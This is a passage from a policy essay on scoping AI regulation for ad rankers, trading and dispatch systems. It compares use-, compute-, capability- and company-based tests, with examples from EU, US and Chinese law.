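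Reach is easier to count, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) already uses it to decide which platforms have the strictest duties. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) consider market share a weak sign of a platform's power, because an account is usually free and an inactive one counts as much as an active one. National totals can also hide local power, as when two petrol stations with very few customers are the only ones in their town.

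### Measuring influence directly

Hardt and colleagues propose measuring how much a company could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. They call this performative power:

P = the maximum, over possible changes f, of the average over people u of E[distance(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what person u does now, z_f(u) is what the same person would do after change f, and E is the expected value, which averages over chance. The investigator chooses the group of people, the behaviour and the set of changes to consider.

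Suppose three people watch 2, 3 and 4 hours of gambling videos a week, and would watch 1, 3 and 2 hours under a different ranking. The differences are 1, 0 and 2 hours, so the average is 1 hour. If no other change in the set has a larger effect, P is 1 hour. The calculation doesn't require anyone to inspect the model or define the market.

Platforms already run experiments that could supply such figures. But each person in an A/B test gets only one version, so the company learns the average change, not each person's. If a new feed makes one user in ten watch an hour more and another one in ten watch an hour less, the average change is zero, although the average distance, which ignores direction, is 0.2 hours. A/B tests therefore give a minimum for P. Hardt and colleagues derive such a minimum from an earlier study of search ads, in which the top position earned 0.0048 more clicks per showing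 than the second, an increase of 21%.

Outsiders can sometimes run the experiment themselves. For *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared. They recorded about 57,000 clicks by 85 people over five months. When the extension swapped Google's top two results, the original top result's share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. The study was a response to the EU's Google Shopping case, in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

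This method is harder to apply to prices, because everyone in a market may face the same price. To measure the effect of petrol pricing software, a regulator might have to switch it off on randomly chosen days, and one day's effects could carry over into the next.

### Why the choice of measure matters

Suppose one advertising model raises conversions by 5% across a billion users, and another raises them by 30% for ten thousand of those users. Without either model, each user would make one purchase a month through ads.

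| Measure | Large model | Small model | Which ranks higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra purchases per user each month | 0.05 | 0.30 | Small |
| Total extra purchases each month | 50 million | 3,000 | Large |
| Average over the whole billion people | 0.05 | 0.000003 | Large |

The first and last rows both use Hardt and colleagues' approach and differ only in which people the investigator counts. Percentages can also mislead. If the ten thousand users would otherwise buy something only once every ten months, a 30% gain is 0.03 extra purchases a month each, and the large model ranks higher in every row.

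Lawmakers should choose the measure that fits the law's purpose. They have reason to use the effect per user in a law against manipulating individuals, especially if the ten thousand are people in debt who see ads for expensive loans. The total makes more sense for a law about whole markets or elections.

A rise in conversions is not necessarily harmful. Some of the extra buyers may have found better shoes, and others may have bought from one shop instead of another. A system can also do harm without raising conversions. Suppose a job ad attracts 50 applications from men and 50 from women, and a new ranker changes this to 80 from men and 20 from women. The total stays at 100, so a regulator who measured only conversions would see no effect. The regulator has to measure an outcome close to the harm, in this case women's share of the people who see the ad.

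Hardt and colleagues accept that power and harm are different, and would use their measure of power to flag cases for further investigation. Some systems need oversight even if they barely change anyone's behaviour. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) recommends governance for all high-stakes predictions, such as credit scores and bail decisions, regardless of how much they influence what they predict. A measure of influence is therefore a reasonable trigger for closer testing of ad rankers and feeds, but it shouldn't be the only one.

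### Can regulators rely on such tests?

A developer can test a model's abilities only after training, and its effect on the public only once people use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that this makes some duties hard to impose, such as rules on handling training data. The delay is a serious problem for a model that someone could steal and misuse as soon as it exists. It matters less for an ad ranker, which a platform can try on 1% of its users before a full launch and test again every year.

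*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones. It therefore proposes using capability tests to adjust compute thresholds, not to trigger duties directly. Compute is a poor substitute for capability tests when the system is a ranker, but the objection still has some force. A regulator who checks only how a ranker handles job ads will not notice if it harms teenagers' sleep.

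The companies also own the tests. *The California Report* draws on an earlier New York AI policy to warn that a law may achieve little if each company decides whether it is covered. The DSA partly addresses this by giving approved researchers access to very large platforms' data. The European Commission (2025) adopted detailed rules for that access in July 2025. The draft specifically mentioned A/B tests, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data Sharing and the Delegated Act of Europe's DSA*. Researchers must specify the data they want, which is difficult when they can't see what exists, and show that the request is necessary and proportionate (Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access*). The rules don't cover smaller platforms or trading firms.

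Browser extensions let researchers run tests without the company's permission, but they can only rearrange what reaches the browser. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also recruited people they trusted, who may not behave like other users. Outside tests can show that a company's own figures are implausible, but a regulator would still need access to the company's systems to test an ad auction properly.

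Companies could try to game the results. Uuk and colleagues warn that a developer might deliberately fail a test of generality to escape regulation, which would not hurt its business if customers never used the weakened version. A company could also test each small update only against the previous version. Twenty updates that each raise conversions by 1% raise them by 22% in total, but no single test would show more than 1%.

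A permanent comparison group would make both tricks harder. A platform could give a random 0.1% of users a simple ranking for a year, and the regulator could compare them with everyone else. The comparison would show the combined effect of the small gains. To make its ranker look weak, the platform would have to weaken it for the other 99.9% of users and lose revenue. It could instead secretly improve the simple ranking, so the regulator would have to specify that ranking in advance and check that the platform doesn't change it.

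Keeping a benchmark secret also makes it harder to game, but then a company can't know in advance whether the law applies to it. US banks have faced a similar problem. The Federal Reserve tests whether large banks could survive a hypothetical recession, and the results affect how much capital they must hold. Industry plaintiffs sued in December 2024, arguing that the Fed violated due process and administrative law by not disclosing its test models, according to a statement in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*.

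The Federal Reserve later voted 6–1 to seek comments on publishing the models. Critics feared that banks would game them (GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*). In February 2026, the Federal Reserve was still reviewing the comments and planned to use mostly the previous year's models (the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology*, 2026).

An AI regulator could publish the abilities it tests, the scoring method and the threshold, and keep only the questions secret. A test of influence would need almost no secrecy. If a platform knows the regulator will measure how unequally it delivers job ads, it can improve its result by delivering them more equally, which is what the regulator wants.

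## Can a law be scoped by use, by company, or by a combination of tests?

A regulator who scopes a law by capability has to test a system to find out whether the law applies to it. Scoping by use or by company is simpler, because a platform knows whether it sells job ads and an accountant can work out what it spends on research. But neither fact shows how powerful the platform's optimizers are.

### Six requirements for a definition

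Schuett draws six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US law. A definition should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. It should be precise and understandable, because people must be able to tell what the law demands of them. It should be practicable, meaning that someone can apply it with little effort and the information they usually have. And it should be flexible enough to survive technical change. He rates the term "AI" against these requirements, along with three alternatives:

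| Is the definition... | "AI" | Technique | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not over-inclusive? | No | No | Yes | No |
| not under-inclusive? | No | No | No | No |
| precise? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| understandable? | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| practicable? | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| flexible? | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

The ratings for capability look too favorable. Schuett has simple abilities in mind, such as whether a machine can physically move things, but an ad ranker's influence on its users is much harder to establish.

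Schuett argues that "AI" is an extremely vague term, and that leaving it to judges, who regularly handle vague terms, only changes who has to solve the problem. The dispute over whether logistic regression "infers" supports his view. He called the definition in the EU's 2021 proposal an "empty shell" because the attached lists of techniques and high-risk uses largely determined what the law would cover. The final Act dropped the list of techniques, so its coverage depends more on the definition.

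Schuett recommends combining elements to define a law's scope. His example is a law covering facial recognition (an application) that is used by law enforcement and based on supervised learning (a technique that learns from labelled examples). A similar law on job ads might cover systems that choose who sees a vacancy, use a model trained on past responses, and act without a person approving each choice. This law would apply to Facebook's ad system but not to a website that shows the same vacancy to every visitor.

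Combining elements this way makes a definition narrower and more precise, as Schuett intends. But each condition joined by "and" can only remove systems from the law, so this approach can't fix under-inclusion, which is the one problem that all three of his alternatives share. A legislator who worries about omissions has to join some conditions with "or" and accept that the law will wrongly cover more systems.

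### What a list of uses does well and badly

A use-based law can target a specific harm. If the concern is who sees job ads, the law can cover every system that places them, large or small, and an authority that already handles employment discrimination can enforce it.

This approach also suits how engineers build most learned optimizers. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes a predictive model as one built for an intended task that its developers can express in specific training data. A regulator can therefore know roughly what the model is for before anyone uses it, which is much harder with a chatbot.

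A list still covers only the harms its drafters foresaw. The EU's list also misses accidental effects because it depends on the purpose the provider declares. Any list is hard to apply to a ranker that places many kinds of ads.

A use-based law can also burden the wrong company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to write impact assessments and risk plans for AI that made consequential decisions, and it defined a decision very broadly. An employer that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, which it could not inspect. The EU Act partly avoids this problem by placing most of its high-risk duties on the provider.

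### Adding a use to the EU's list

The European Commission can lengthen the list of high-risk uses without a new act of Parliament. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, an annotated copy of the provision, it may add a use if two conditions hold:

- the systems are intended for one of the eight areas already on the list
- they pose at least as much risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already there.

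To judge the risk, the Commission must consider how widely companies use the system, what harm it has already done, whether people can opt out, and how easily someone could reverse its effects. A large feed ranker might count as risky by several of these criteria. But the Commission can act only if the first condition also holds, which again depends on the system's *intended* use.

Housing ads have the best chance of being added to the list. The Commission could argue that access to a home falls under essential services, one of the eight areas. The risk would be easy to compare with that of job ads, which are already listed, since the same ranker may deliver both. Parcel routing and proprietary trading don't fit any of the eight areas, so covering them would require legislation. The European Commission's *Article 112* doesn't require the Commission to report on whether to add new areas until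 August 2, 2028.

The European Commission has to review the list of uses every year. Its first review, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out in May 2026 and added none. Most of the member states that responded thought it was too early to change the list, because the duties attached to it had not yet begun. Around 20% of the 547 responses to a public consultation proposed additions. The Commission decided to keep monitoring several of these ideas, including tenant screening and infrastructure software that is not a safety component. It will also monitor addictive design as a possible addition to the banned practices.

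The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database. About 10% of them probably fell within the eight areas, and many of those did not clearly match a listed use. Most of the mismatches the Commission flagged concerned political disinformation. The database relies mainly on media reports, so it is a poor source of evidence on skewed ad delivery, which researchers had to uncover by buying ads.

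The next review is due in 2026. Even if it recommends an addition, the Commission may have to wait until December 2, 2027 to make it, because Article 7 doesn't apply until then, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### China's law on what algorithms do

China has regulated several kinds of learned optimizer by function since March 2022. The rules, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), do not define AI at all. They apply to internet services that use algorithms to provide information to users in any of five ways:

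- generating or synthesizing content
- pushing personalised recommendations
- ranking and selecting
- searching and filtering
- dispatching and making decisions.

The definition covers hand-written ranking rules as well as neural networks, regardless of training compute. It clearly includes ad rankers, feeds and courier dispatch, the last of which the EU's Digital Services Act leaves out of its own functional definition. But the phrase "to provide information to users" excludes a model that coordinates warehouse robots and a trading firm's in-house price forecaster, because neither has users in this sense.

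The duties are broad. Companies must regularly check their models, data and results, and may not build models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They must explain the basic principles of their algorithms and let users switch off personalisation. Dispatch platforms must protect workers' pay and rest, and sellers may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

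The dispatch rule responded to a harm that was already documented. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), food delivery drivers, investigative journalists and academics helped to shape the rule. But regulators weakened protection against discrimination, the advertising harm with the strongest evidence, by removing a draft ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" from the final text.

The provisions are also a tool of political control, since they require platforms to promote "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and in lists of trending topics. A democratic legislature could adopt the functional definition without these duties.

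### What the registry shows, and what has changed

Providers of services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" must register their algorithms within ten working days of launch. The provisions define neither phrase. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published the first 30 filings in August 2022.

The public part of a filing contains very little information. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) quotes the entry for trending searches on Weibo, a social network. The entry describes a formula anyone could have guessed, which adds up measures of search, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient".

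Companies give the CAC more information than it publishes. Sheehan and Du found from screenshots in the registry's user manual that companies must name every dataset used in training, state whether the algorithm takes in personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. They found no sign that the CAC gets the code or the model. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) reports that companies complete the self-assessment on the CAC's own templates, and that the focus for recommendation and ranking is on bias, manipulation and user autonomy. Without access to the model, the CAC depends heavily on what companies tell it.

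Most of the visible changes have come after enforcement campaigns. In November 2024, more than two and a half years after the provisions took effect, the CAC gave companies three months to fix their algorithms. Fortune (2024) reported that the campaign's targets included feeds that show people only what they already like, discounts that vary by demographic group, and unrealistic delivery times. By January 2025, the delivery company Meituan had removed penalties for late deliveries and introduced a compulsory rest after 12 hours of riding, according to Caixin Global's *Tightening the Rulebook to Make China's Internet Platforms Fairer* (2025).

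A second campaign followed in January 2026, when the CAC issued a trial list of prohibited practices for delivery, ride-hailing, freight and online shopping, China Daily reported. By May, 14 platforms had made 63 changes and 139 further commitments (TechNode, *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules*, 2026).

These are the regulator's own counts of what companies did and promised. They don't show whether riders have fewer accidents or customers pay fairer prices. The head of the CAC, who signed the 2022 provisions, writes in an essay on governing the online environment that some platforms still put traffic before responsibility (Zhuang, 2026, *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*).

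The penalties may be part of the reason. The provisions' own fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000), a trivial sum for a company like Meituan. Regulators can also order a service to suspend updates, which would harm the company far more. For breaches of the rules on couriers and prices, the provisions refer regulators to other laws.

China's experience is good evidence that lawmakers can cover ranking and dispatch software without defining AI, but much weaker evidence that a registry improves what those systems do.

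### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers as whole companies, much as many US financial rules depend on the size of the institution. The rules could, for example, apply to a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on "covered" AI research and development.

A company-based law would be especially useful for optimizers that train continuously, because a model-based law requires somebody to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. A company-based law can instead require regular reports on everything the company trains or runs, so nobody has to decide which of GEM's daily updates belong to which model. It can also cover risks that depend on several systems together. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money in financial markets, where the danger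 may come partly from its other models, strategies or staff.

Even so, Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would not apply to a company just because it runs a large advertising or trading model. Research is "covered" only if its express or foreseeable aim is a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, with reasoning comparable to a person's. The trigger therefore still depends on generality, through its definition of spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they do not consider how to regulate narrow machine learning.

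Meta would almost certainly be covered, because it also builds language models. Any requirements for GEM would depend on whether the law's duties applied to all of Meta's models or only to its frontier ones. An advertising company that trained only rankers, or a trading firm that only forecast prices, would have no covered spending.

Suppose a legislator dropped the generality condition and counted all AI research. At the rental price of $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, a year's use of XTX Markets' 25,000 GPUs would cost

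25,000 × 8,760 × $3 ≈ $657 million

so XTX would fall short of the threshold unless its salaries and other research costs made up the difference. Jane Street's $6 billion contract with CoreWeave would come to $1.2 billion a year over five years, but only about $860 million over seven. The same hardware could put a firm on either side of the line, depending on the length of a contract.

The 4,000 GPUs assumed for GEM would cost about $105 million a year, so GEM alone would be far below the threshold. LinkedIn's much smaller ranker would be even further below it. But Microsoft owns LinkedIn, so a law that adds up spending across companies under common control would include LinkedIn anyway.

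### Objections to a company test

Companies might split their research among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that cheating would be obvious among the handful of firms at the frontier. The second point is weaker for narrow optimizers, because many more companies build them.

They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies too small for the threshold. They think a company-based law would still be necessary then, but concede that they have no very good answer for the systems it leaves out. In advertising, small models like Kuaishou's already pose this problem.

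The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has an interest in the outcome because it invests in AI startups, objects to thresholds based on development. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, it argues that training cost and compute do not separate small developers from large ones, because small teams can build costly models. It prefers to regulate use and set thresholds by revenue. The same criticism applies to research spending, since a well-funded startup could spend $1 billion on research before it had any customers.

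Revenue probably tracks an ad ranker's reach better than research spending does, but a revenue threshold alone would also cover a supermarket chain that forecasts milk sales with a regression.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that company thresholds need updating less often than compute thresholds. LawAI, a legal research institute, agrees that compute thresholds can become obsolete but does not see this as a reason to abandon them. Governments set cutoffs on continuous quantities in other fields too, and can change them. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can already amend its threshold by delegated act.

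A test that counted all spending on compute would have the further advantage of covering inference, the computing a model does when it is in use, along with techniques such as Kuaishou's more thorough search. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the compute rules it surveys attaches a duty to inference.

A law can combine these tests. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses definitions based on a mix of technical inputs, capability measures and context of use, and California's heaviest duties already apply only to companies that meet both a compute test and a revenue test. But most of this debate concerns general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) mentions dangerous narrow systems only in brackets, as a possible addition.

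### Six systems and three purposes

The systems below are hypothetical, with figures chosen to resemble the real ones.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Owner and use |
|---|---|---|
| A. Frontier chatbot | 5 × 10²⁶ | An AI company that spends billions on general-purpose models |
| B. GEM-scale advertising model | 3 × 10²⁵ | A platform that also builds language models; ranks all ads, including job ads |
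| C. Advertising model with 0.3 billion parameters | 10²¹ | A smaller platform with no general-purpose research; also ranks job ads |
| D. Warehouse coordination model | 10²² | A retailer that also spends billions on general-purpose models |
| E. Trading model | 2 × 10²⁵ | A firm that trains it for a month on 25,000 private GPUs |
| F. Linear-regression bidder | Negligible | A recruitment agency; sets the bid for showing a vacancy to each person |

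Four laws each use one test:

- **Use:** the system helps to choose who sees job ads, whether or not it counts as AI.
- **Compute:** training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, with no generality condition.
- **Capability:** the system can find and exploit software flaws by itself.
- **Company:** the owner meets Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger, and the law then covers all its models.

A fifth law applies only to systems that meet both the compute and the company test, while a sixth applies to systems that meet either the use or the capability test.

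Suppose the law has one of three purposes. To prevent AI-enabled hacking, it should cover only the chatbot (A). To prevent unequal delivery of job ads, it should cover B, C and F, since a bidder that offers more for some people than for others can also skew an audience. To prevent market crashes, it should cover only the trading model (E). Each cell in the table gives wrongful inclusions first, then omissions.

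| Test | Systems covered | Hacking | Job ads | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | B, C, F | 3 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 1 |
| Compute | A, B, E | 2 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 0 |
| Capability | A | 0 / 0 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| Company | A, B, D | 2 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 |
| Compute and company | A, B | 1 / 0 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 1 |
| Use or capability | A, B, C, F | 3 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 4 / 1 |

The capability test makes no errors if the law's purpose is to prevent hacking. If the purpose is fair delivery of job ads, it misses every relevant system and includes an irrelevant one. The use test makes no errors for job ads, but for hacking it misses every relevant system and includes an irrelevant one. If the purpose is to prevent crashes, the compute and capability tests each make two errors, but only the compute test catches the trading model. It is therefore the better of the two when missing a system does more harm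 than requiring an unnecessary notice.

Requiring a system to meet both the compute test and the company test excludes the trading model, which the compute test alone covers. That improves a law on hacking, where the trading model was wrongly included, but defeats the purpose of a law on crashes. Adding a generality condition to the compute test, like the one in EU and Californian law, would leave only the chatbot, so the result would match the capability test in every column.

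The comparison favors the use test because whoever wrote the test already knew about job ads. A legislator writing in 2018, before Ali and colleagues published their audit, might not have listed them. The use test would then have covered none of the six systems, while the compute and company tests would still have covered the large advertising platform. But once someone has documented a harm, a legislator can add the use to the list and attach a duty to that use alone. For example, adding trading with its own duties would reduce the errors for crashes to zero without requiring a stress test for an ad ranker.

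The table also counts each system once, although some are more common than others. Very few companies train frontier chatbots, but thousands of businesses could run a regression that sets bids. A law against hacking that wrongly included the bidder would burden far more companies than one that wrongly included the GEM-scale model.
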